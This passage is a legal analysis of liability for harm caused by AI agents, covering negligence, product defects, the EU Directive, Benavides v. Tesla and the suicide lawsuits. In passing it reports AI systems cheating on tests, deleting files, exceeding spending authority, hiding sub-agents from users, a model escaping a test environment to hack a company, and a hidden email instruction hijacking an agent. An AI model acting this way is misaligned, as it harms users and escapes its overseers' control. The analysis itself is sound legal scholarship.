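The date of publication matters, because a court judges a company by what it should have known when it acted. A report published in October cannot show that a hospital was careless in June. OpenAI itself may be judged differently, because it could have learned of the June incidents in June. An incident can therefore put a developer on notice months before its customers, and a delay in warning them may itself be careless. A developer that publishes nothing to protect itself would gain less protection than it might hope, because American claimants can usually demand internal records once a lawsuit begins, and its silence would leave other companies and their customers less well informed.

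A list of incidents shows that something can happen, but not how often. Nineteen cases could come from a thousand runs or from a billion, so the list does not provide the probability that Hand's formula requires. Gray Swan's figures are rates, but they come from 25 scenarios, and ordinary office work may give an agent many more opportunities to cheat, or far fewer. The figures also measure cheating rather than damage. An agent that fakes a test result may never delete anybody's records, and a company could fairly say that a cheating rate gave it no specific warning of deletion.

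A high rate doesn't prove that anybody was careless either. Herbosch regards an agent's performance at its intended task as the most important evidence of whether its developer took care, but warns that no single number measures that performance. A system that reads medical scans can miss a tumour or raise a false alarm, and missing a tumour is usually much worse. A model that often cheats may be safe for drafting birthday messages, but even rare cheating may make supervision necessary in a hospital. Test results can also help the defence if they show that the developer looked for the problem and reduced it as far as was reasonable.

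Finally, a cheating rate may not prove factual cause. Suppose a company carelessly chose a model that cheats in 8.0 per cent of runs over one that cheats in 4.1 per cent, and a customer lost money when the chosen model cheated. The customer has to show that the better model would probably have behaved properly on that task. If the two models tend to cheat on different tasks, it almost certainly would have. But if the better model cheats only on tasks where the worse one also cheats, it would have cheated in about 51 per cent of those cases (4.1 divided by 8.0), and the claim would narrowly fail. If the rates were instead 62.8 per cent for the chosen model and 0.8 per cent for the better one, the figure would be about 1 per cent, and the customer would succeed on this point. When the rates are close, the customer would need to run the same task on both models, which may be possible if somebody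 has kept the logs.

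## Designer fault: careless design, defects and dangers nobody could have known

A claimant must show that the developer was careless or, under product liability, that it supplied something defective. Showing that the developer could have foreseen the harm is not enough on its own. Much of the evidence is the same for both claims, but the court assesses the developer's conduct in a negligence claim and what it supplied in a product liability claim.

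### What a claimant must show in negligence

The bookkeeping customer could argue that the developer tested the model too little, left out a safeguard, failed to warn the software company of a known weakness, or failed to look for and fix problems after release.

Testing is central to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California lawsuit over the suicide of teenager Adam Raine. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week to launch a model one day before a Google release. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on mental health.

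A claimant who proves that testing was poor must also show that better testing would have prevented the harm. The bookkeeping customer would have to persuade a court that more tests would have revealed the deletion problem, and that the developer would then have fixed it. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims, because nobody can tell how an opaque model would have turned out if it had been tested better.

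Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation once carelessness is clear. Hardly anyone can prove that they would have obeyed a warning they never received, so some courts presume they would have. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and an accident of that type happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Under that rule, a jury might find for the customer even in the earlier example, where the two models had similar cheating rates and the better one had only a 49 per cent chance of behaving properly.

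A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. If the developer had told the software company that the model sometimes mistakes live folders for duplicates, the company could have kept the backups out of the model's reach. The company would not have known to do this from a general notice that AI makes mistakes.

The duty to monitor may be more demanding for AI companies than for most manufacturers. The maker of the *Olympia*'s steering rope could not inspect it at sea, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can often see how people use the model and change it within days.

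### What makes a product defective

American product liability law covers manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one item differ from its intended design, such as a cracked bottle, and the seller is liable no matter how carefully the item was made. Ramakrishnan thinks a model's bad tendencies probably don't qualify, because they affect the whole product line. Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. That seems right if a corrupted batch of data made the model depart from the developer's plan, but if the developer planned to use poor data, the defect is in the design.

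Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under one of them, the risk-benefit test, jurors compare the danger of the design with the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. Many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative existed. California's standard jury instruction is more generous to claimants. Once the claimant proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

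In the earlier worked example, the $15 confirmation step was worth its cost, so an agent without it is defective. An agent with the step still caused a loss once in 20,000 runs, but the only further precaution was not worth its cost. That agent is therefore not defective, and the victim recovers nothing. Hand's formula in negligence gives the same result. The Californian claimant's advantage is that the company has to produce the figures.

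Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. An agent that fails once in 20,000 runs could be defective under this test, since few people expect a tidying program to erase their backups. But clear warnings may lower expectations, and the test works badly when the victim is not the user, as with the bookkeeping customer. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a claimant sued a fertiliser manufacturer after a third party used its product to make a weapon. The claim failed because the claimant could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

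### Whether software is a product

Neither test applies unless the agent is a product. Traditionally, a product was a physical thing sold to someone, such as a kettle. A company that runs software on its own servers and changes it every week looks more like a service provider. Software can also resemble a book, and courts are reluctant to make publishers strictly liable for the contents of books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of an encyclopedia liable for dangerously wrong information about mushrooms, partly out of concern for free speech.

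Recent decisions conflict on whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that a Missouri appeals court treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product in 2025. In 2023 a federal judge in California accepted that some features of social media platforms could be products, while a California state judge held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida held that a chatbot was a product. By January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle.

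The comparison with books is much weaker for agents than for chatbots, because a reader can decide whether to believe a false statement, but the bookkeeping customer had no chance to decide whether the agent should delete the folder. The usual reasons for holding sellers strictly liable also apply to an agent that a company sells to many customers, while software that a consultant writes for one client is closer to a service.

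### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan is open to product liability for AI but thinks negligence should be the main tool for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build chatbots and agents. His best argument is that product liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. A developer can also cause harm with an unreleased model by letting a thief copy it, lending it to an unreliable tester, or using it inside the company. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI had not sold to anyone escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. Negligence law's duty to take reasonable care applies in all these cases.

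He also thinks product law can lead jurors to ask the wrong question. Suppose employees ignored alerts that a customer was misusing a model. The model may have no defect, but the company was careless. Catherine Sharkey, a leading supporter of product liability for AI, answers that a claimant can cite the developer's choices about data and testing as evidence of a defect. Her argument works better for testing than for ignored alerts. The problem hardly arises in the bookkeeping case, because a missing confirmation prompt is plainly part of the design.

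Ramakrishnan objects to broader strict liability because developers would pay for the harm their models cause but would not receive all the benefits. If a user asks for code that could be used in an attack, a strictly liable developer has good reason to refuse, even if most people who ask are honest. Supporters of strict liability suggest subsidising beneficial activities. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about this code, and that a government could hardly design a separate subsidy for every useful capability.

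He also argues that strict liability works badly when a disaster would bankrupt the company. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The table shows what each programme would cost the developer.

| Programme | Price | Remaining risk | Total expected cost under strict liability | Total expected cost if negligence law requires the advanced programme |
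|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer adds the expected loss of its $5 billion to the price of each programme, and the basic programme is the cheapest. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for a disaster if it has adopted the advanced programme, so that programme becomes the cheapest.

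The example also shows a limit that Ramakrishnan understates. Negligence can improve on strict liability here, but it still cannot make a company take account of losses it could never pay. Hand's formula would require the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm. But if courts required it, the developer would compare $200 million with $60 million and go back to the basic programme.

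Ramakrishnan answers Weil's complaint that negligence courts rarely ask whether a company should have released a product at all by citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014). In that case, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for marketing a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerous behaviour, had pleaded that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; developers pleaded instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This evidence shows that a court could hold a release negligent, but not that many will. The judge in Walters's case against OpenAI refused to treat releasing ChatGPT as careless in itself.

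He concedes that negligence has problems of its own. To fill the "remedial black hole", he proposes that courts recognise a new duty not to carelessly release agents that might do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. That duty would cover the fraudulent sales agent, though perhaps not an agent that deletes a folder by mistake.

He worries most that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers. A test report that reveals a risk can help a claimant prove causation, and it can expose the company to punitive damages if the company released the model anyway. Strict liability would not solve this, because punitive damages would still depend on what the company knew. He concludes that governments must require developers to investigate risks before release, with independent people checking that they do.

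### Proving a fault nobody can see

A claimant who cannot find out what went wrong may ask the court to infer carelessness from the accident itself, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*. In the classic English example, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to explain why it fell. Older American versions of the doctrine require the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which is hard to show when a developer, a deployer and a user each control part of an agent. Under the newer version in the *Restatement (Third)*, the court may infer negligence if such accidents ordinarily happen because a class of people to which the defendant belongs was negligent.

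Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) contains a similar rule for defects. A court may infer that a product was defective, without proof of the specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the showroom, the buyer does not have to identify the broken part.

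Both rules work less well for an agent with a known low error rate. In the worked example, a run is ten times as likely to cause a loss without the confirmation step as with it. If half of all runs lack the step, there is a 91 per cent chance that a given loss came from one of them, and the inference of carelessness is strong. If only one run in 20 lacks it, the chance falls to 34 per cent. The inference depends on how common carelessness is and how much it raises the accident rate, so it weakens as the industry improves. Section 3 has the same weakness, because even an agent with no design defect occasionally causes a loss. The claimant must also address other possible causes, such as the office manager's vague instruction.

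Ramakrishnan's proposal to let claimants reach the jury with evidence of the malfunction alone would add a special rule to negligence for what he calls behavioural malfunctions. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. He suggests several possible definitions of a malfunction:

- behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it
- behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety
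- behaviour that the developer specifically intended the model to avoid

A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide probably meets all of these. Deleting the folder is not much like a crime, but it meets the second definition and probably the third. His justification is that such behaviour suggests the developer either missed a serious risk or knew of it and released the model anyway. This is persuasive for the chatbot, but less so for a rare error that the developer had measured and reduced as far as was reasonable. Under the rule, the bookkeeping customer's case should be heard, but a developer with good records should still be able to win.

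Some scholars would avoid these inferences by comparing an AI system's error rate with that of careful people. Ramakrishnan objects that once most doctors use the same diagnostic model, comparing it with doctors largely means comparing it with itself. For general agents, nobody knows whether to compare a system with others built on the same model or with others that do the same job. Even a low error rate would not prove that the design was careful, because an agent could lose fewer files than a human clerk and still lack a $15 safeguard that would prevent most of its mistakes.

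### The European Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles whether software is a product. Article 4 expressly includes it, and an explanatory recital says that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The new rules apply to products that companies first place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) records. The old rules cover products from before 9 December, so neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this by changing the date to 8 December.

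The Directive would not help the bookkeeping customer. Only natural persons can claim, and the harm must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, or destroyed or corrupted data. Article 6 excludes data used for professional purposes, such as business accounts. A family could claim if its household agent erased its photographs.

The Directive does not bind companies directly, so each member state must pass its own law by 9 December. Covington (2025), in a survey updated on 19 June 2026, found that Hungary had adopted its law and nine other countries had published bills. One of them was Germany, where parliament was due to vote on 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. A press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the bill had passed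 that week. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants against private companies will mostly have to rely on the old law for now.

Article 7 defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. This avoids the problem in the fertiliser case, because the test is not limited to the buyer's expectations. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release.

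A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Under Article 11(2), it loses that defence if the defect came from software, an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the matter was still within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that can still update its model cannot use the superseding-cause argument Scherer described and blame what the model learned after release. A company that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer.

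### Presumptions of defect and causation

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation.

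Article 10(4) covers claimants who still face excessive difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link, particularly because of technical complexity. They need only show that the defect or link is likely, and the court must then presume it. This could matter a good deal in Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced of a fact, but perhaps very little in Ireland, where claimants already only have to show that a fact is more likely than not.

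The family with the erased photographs could probably rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions. The company could argue in rebuttal that nobody is entitled to expect an agent that never makes a mistake. If an inexpensive confirmation prompt would have saved the photographs, that argument should fail. If the company included every sensible safeguard, the result is harder to predict, because the Directive does not require courts to weigh costs against benefits as American jurors do.

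### Dangers nobody could have discovered

Article 11 does not list act of God or unavoidable accident as a defence. The nearest equivalent is the development-risk defence, which excuses a company that proves nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge.

The defence is narrow because it depends on whether the defect was discoverable, not on what the company knew or what its competitors usually did. The EU's Court of Justice, interpreting similar words in the old directive, held in 1997 that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced, provided that it was accessible. A developer therefore gains nothing under this defence by refusing to test its model, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry about deliberate ignorance.

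In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the old directive, patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which. The High Court held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even though nobody could have found the infection in a particular bag. The ruling suggests that a developer that knows its agent erases the wrong files once in 20,000 runs cannot use the defence by arguing that it could not predict which run would go wrong. The claimant would still have to prove that an agent with that error rate is defective.

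The defence might succeed if a model had a wholly new kind of flaw that the best available methods could not detect. The parties would argue about how broadly to describe the flaw, as they do over foreseeability. The blood case supports the claimant's broader description.

A developer that still updates its model probably loses the defence once researchers can find the flaw, even if nobody could have found it at release. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which" the manufacturer controlled it, and the reference to control would be pointless if the manufacturer could simply choose the earlier date.

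Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that deny the defence, or introduce new ones for particular product categories if the public interest justifies it. According to Covington, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and six other countries chose to keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular sectors, while Finland's draft omits it. A victim in Sweden could therefore have to bear the loss from an undiscoverable flaw, even though the manufacturer could be liable for the same flaw in Finland.

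American law often reaches a result similar to the defence's through its definition of a defect. California's jury instruction, for example, refers to whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product.

### When somebody else contributed to the damage

Suppose a stranger sends the family an email containing a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it and erases the photographs. In an American negligence claim, the company could argue that the stranger's crime was a superseding cause. Under Article 13 of the Directive, a third party's act does not reduce the company's liability to the victim if a defect also caused the damage. If the agent was defective because it followed instructions in any email, the company must compensate the family in full. The company can then try to recover some of the money from the stranger under national law, but it, rather than the family,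 bears the risk that the stranger is never found.

The attack still matters to whether the agent was defective. If the stranger used an extraordinary method to get past good safeguards, the agent may have been as safe as anyone was entitled to expect.

If the model's developer and the company that built it into the agent are both liable, the family can claim the whole amount from either. Under Article 15, neither can use a contract term to limit what it owes the family. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the family was also at fault, for example by switching off the agent's confirmation prompts.

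## User and deployer fault, and dividing the loss

A family that switches off its agent's confirmation prompts and then loses its photographs has helped to cause its own loss. A court could find that the family was the sole legal cause and award nothing, even if the agent had a defect. It could also find that the maker is not liable because the family used the agent in a way the maker had no reason to expect. Or it could find both the family and the maker at fault and reduce the award.

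A defence of sole cause succeeds when the defect made no difference, or so little that a court disregards it. In *Kroon v. Beech Aircraft* (1980), a federal appeals court applying Florida law held that an aeroplane's design had not caused a crash, because the pilot had been careless in the pre-flight checks. The family would lose on this ground if it had left the prompts on and clicked "yes" without reading them, since it would probably have done the same with a better prompt.

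Misuse frees a maker from liability only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. People stand on chairs, for example, so a chair must bear a standing adult. Florida's courts have been readier to excuse makers when the misuse was deliberate and obviously dangerous, as in *Grieco v. Daiho Sangyo* (2022), where a driver inhaled a cleaning spray to get high and then crashed. The defense is harder for a company that makes a general-purpose agent and invites customers to try it on almost anything. It might still work against a hobbyist who bypasses a note-taking agent's access controls and connects it to a gas boiler.

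Under comparative fault, the court gives each party a percentage of the fault and reduces the claimant's award by the claimant's share. If the photographs were worth £1,000 and the family was 30 per cent to blame, it recovers £700. England has no fixed cut-off, but most American states refuse any award to a claimant whose share is more than about half, and a handful keep the old rule that any carelessness by the claimant defeats the claim.

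### When the victim is not the user

The bookkeeping customer gave the agent no instructions, so the office manager's carelessness cannot reduce the customer's claim, but it may make the bookkeeping firm liable as well. Suppose a court puts 20 per cent of the fault on the AI developer, 50 per cent on the software company and 30 per cent on the bookkeeping firm, and the software company is insolvent. Leaving aside the doubts about economic loss, how much the customer receives depends on whether each party owes only its own share or is liable for the whole loss.

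| | Share of fault | Each owes only its share | Each is liable for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer pays | 20% | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| Software company pays | 50% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bookkeeping firm pays | 30% | £12,000 | £24,000 |
| Customer receives | | £20,000 | £40,000 |

The last column assumes that the two solvent companies split the missing £20,000 in proportion to their fault. English law generally makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole of a loss they caused together. Florida generally limits each to its own share, and that rule cost the victims a great deal of money in the best-known trial so far involving a driver and an automated system.

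### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously hurt. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and did not brake.

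McGee accepted that watching the road was his job and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. Tesla argued that he was therefore the sole cause and asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial. She refused in June 2025. According to Stempel (2025), she reasoned that his admission did not settle the matter, especially since he had also testified that he was counting on Autopilot to prevent a crash; he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury hear the claims about design and warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that one alleged design defect was that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, including on this two-lane road.

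In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports the two compensatory awards from which Tesla's share can be calculated.

| | Full award | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
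| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | $242.57 million |

McGee's 67 per cent share comes to $86.43 million. The victims had sued him separately and settled (Fortune, 2025), so he was not a defendant at the trial, and The Express Tribune (2025) notes that he will not pay that share. The victims bear it, apart from whatever he paid in the settlement. The punitive award was not divided because the jury imposed it to punish Tesla's own conduct. With that award included, Tesla owes nearly twice the whole compensatory award despite having only a third of the fault.

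Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee's share of the fault should at least have been "much closer to 100% than 67%", and that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages Tesla actually owes. That cap would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to $127.7 million and the total to about $170 million. Judge Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also relied on a pre-trial agreement that Tesla says sets the same cap.

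The case then went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to void the verdict or apply the cap, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The punitive award therefore looks less secure than the 33 per cent.

### Products that invite people to stop watching

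McGee plainly failed to supervise the car, but how much that should count against him depends partly on what he had come to expect after three months with Autopilot. People watch a machine less carefully after seeing it get things right hundreds of times, and designers know this. In 2018 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said of drivers that "they just get too used to it" (quoted in The Daily Beast). If the design predictably causes lapses in attention, those lapses are one of the dangers the designer has to deal with, much as the roadworks contractor in *Derdiarian* had to deal with bad drivers.

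Tesla also had evidence that McGee himself misused Autopilot. In those three months he collected 23 "strikeouts", which the car recorded when he ignored its warnings to pay attention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. According to the court's order, Tesla recorded this misuse but neither trained him further nor significantly restricted his access. On the night of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. The strikeouts count against both McGee and Tesla, because he had received ample reminders and Tesla had a record showing that they did not work.

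Tesla's best arguments were about factual cause. The victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have looked for his phone even in an ordinary car, and that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. Tesla's tests suggested that no car sold in 2019 would have braked in time. In its motion, Tesla also argues on policy grounds that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that makers will abandon such features if they have to pay for the harm those drivers cause. The braking evidence is hard to rebut, but it does much less to explain why Tesla let a driver with 23 strikeouts reset the system by stopping for a moment.

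Confirmation prompts on AI agents raise the same difficulty. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent asks the office manager to approve 200 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and she approves the deletion with the rest. Her click is weak evidence of carelessness, because hardly anyone would read the 140th request as closely as the first. The click would be much stronger evidence if the agent asked only before irreversible steps and named the folder, or if she knew it had deleted the wrong files the week before. Her employer may be more at fault than she is, for instance if it gave her the 200 approvals on top of a full day's work.

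### The Uber safety driver

The case against an inattentive supervisor is strongest when the supervisor's only job is to watch the system. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted.

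Mukherjee and Chang (2026) report in *Operational Agency* that prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. They see a pattern in which blame moves to the nearest person who can have a guilty mind, regardless of what that person controlled. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies people's work with automated systems, named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision.

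The contrast with Tesla is partly a difference between criminal and civil law. A prosecutor must prove each defendant's guilt beyond reasonable doubt and cannot assign a company 33 per cent of it, whereas a civil jury can find the driver mostly to blame and still make the company pay. The safety board spread the causes more widely than the prosecution did, also listing Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to deal with their complacency. A civil jury with that report might well have given Uber a larger share than Tesla received, because Uber was the developer, the deployer and the supervisor's employer. But Vasquez's guilty plea shows that someone whose job is to watch an agent can still be held criminally responsible for failing to do so.

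### Misuse pleas after two suicides

In its November 2025 answer in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI pleaded that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It cited terms of use that required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

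This is OpenAI's argument, not a court's finding, and it supports a defence of shared fault better than one of unforeseeable misuse. A company that writes a rule against using its product for self-harm has foreseen that somebody will use it that way. The rule is some evidence that the user acted against instructions. But a court would normally compare a 16-year-old with a careful person of the same age, and a contract term is little evidence of how much care a suicidal teenager could take. The repeated referrals to help matter more, because they bear on whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions.

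Suicide is also a deliberate act, and courts traditionally treated it as a superseding cause. They made exceptions where the defendant's wrong had produced the person's mental state, or where the defendant had a duty to prevent suicide, as a jail or a psychiatric hospital does. Judge Posner's remark about the escaped tiger, made in a case about a prisoner's suicide, explains the second exception. Nobody has custody of a chatbot user, so families have to argue that a company owes a similar duty once a user discloses suicidal thoughts, or that the chatbot worsened the user's condition.

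*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the same question but did not resolve it. Megan Garcia sued over the death in 2024 of her son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 the judge let product liability claims proceed after separating the chatbot's design from its expressive content, as Mukherjee and Chang explain. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the order did not determine what caused the death. The parties had agreed to settle by January 2026, so there was no ruling after trial on whether the suicide broke the chain of causation. The order is useful to later claimants mainly because it let the claims proceed.

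### Sorting cases by who planned the harmful step

Courts in these cases had to decide how much of what happened to attribute to the user. Yao proposes using the interaction log, which records prompts, tool calls and approvals, to decide this. Autonomous drift is one of the patterns a log might show. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people act together by fitting their plans to one another, though Yao does not claim that an AI shares anyone's plans.

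| Type of interaction | Who decides what | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person controls each step | Ordinary law on defects and warnings |
| Collaborative planning, agent carries out | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | The user is treated like someone who hires an independent contractor, and is generally not liable for the means |
| Collaborative planning, person carries out | The agent advises and the person acts | The person must check the advice, and the developer may be liable for concealing uncertainty |
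| Autonomous drift | The agent substitutes an aim of its own | The user's responsibility ends and the developer is strictly liable |

Yao would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. A court would ask whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harm, and whether the agent had permission to take the harmful step. It would also ask whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible. An unauthorised step that still served the user's goal counts as collaborative planning. Deleting a folder to tidy a drive therefore belongs in the table's second row, and the lack of a confirmation prompt counts against whoever designed the agent or gave it access.

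One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship served his goal, but he had never approved it, so Yao looks first at whether the agent's supplier had set a spending cap or required approval. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT only gave advice, and the lawyers themselves filed the brief citing cases it had invented. The lawyers would carry most of the fault if the software had marked the citations as unverified, but the developer's share would grow if it had presented them as real search results.

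If a user makes an informed and specific choice to put an agent into autonomous mode, Yao would let that choice increase the user's share of fault, or even support a defence that the user accepted the risk. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover inventing defamatory claims about a stranger. That limit seems right, especially since a user cannot accept a risk on somebody else's behalf.

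The comparison with contractors leaves a gap because nobody can sue the agent. A homeowner who hires a builder usually escapes liability for the builder's methods, but the injured neighbour can sue the builder, who is often insured. Yao fills the gap by holding the developer or deployer liable, but outside cases of drift the victim would still have to show that one of them had designed or equipped the agent badly. If both took reasonable care, the contractor rule protects the user and the victim recovers nothing. Courts could narrow the gap with an existing exception that makes people liable for carelessly choosing an incompetent contractor. The exception might cover a deployer that picked a model with a published record of cheating, for work where cheating could hurt someone.

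The scheme also depends on the log, which the developer or deployer usually controls. Yao would let courts draw an adverse inference from a missing or selective log. Without that rule, companies would benefit from keeping poor records.

### Steps the user could not see

Even a complete log doesn't show that the user could have intervened. Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on the renewable energy market. CreatorBot launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material, without telling the user that they exist or asking for approval of what they do. The user's ignorance is "structurally guaranteed" by the design, so the user's failure to stop the copying is hardly evidence of fault.

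They call their method "operational agency". It treats three observable features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it:

- the goals the system pursues, as a stand-in for intent
- the consequences it predicts, as a stand-in for foresight
- its safeguards, as a stand-in for the care its makers took

The court then draws a graph of the people, companies and agents involved, and weights each link between them as heavy, moderate or light. If the developer rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly, and CreatorBot's logs contained warnings of infringement before it went ahead, the link from the developer is heavy and the link from the innocent user is light.

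The result changes if the user has read about how CreatorBot tends to behave and tells it to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, because the user is then also strongly linked to the harm. Mukherjee and Chang accept that such a prompt can be a superseding cause, though a developer that made the system easy to exploit may still share liability.

The argument about hidden steps is persuasive, and it fits ordinary negligence law, under which people are not at fault for failing to prevent what they had no means of noticing. The weights are less useful because "heavy" and "light" do not convert into percentages, and two experts could weigh the same email differently. Many real cases will also fall between those of the two users. If the bookkeeping agent listed its deletions in a scrolling panel that the office manager could have opened, they were neither hidden from her nor clearly shown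 to her. A court would have to ask how prominent the panel was and whether the deletions could still be reversed when they appeared there.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that human and machine contributions can become too entangled to separate, and proposes strict or no-fault compensation schemes for the resulting harms. Courts would then not have to assign percentages of responsibility, but compensation would no longer reflect each party's relative fault.

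### How ordinary people assign responsibility

In American trials, jurors usually choose the percentages. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments on how people judge a user, an AI system and its developer. The first had 50 participants and the others about 160 each, all from Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which an AI system and a person contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

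The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. These are the average ratings for causing the loss:

| Story | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack accounts | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 |

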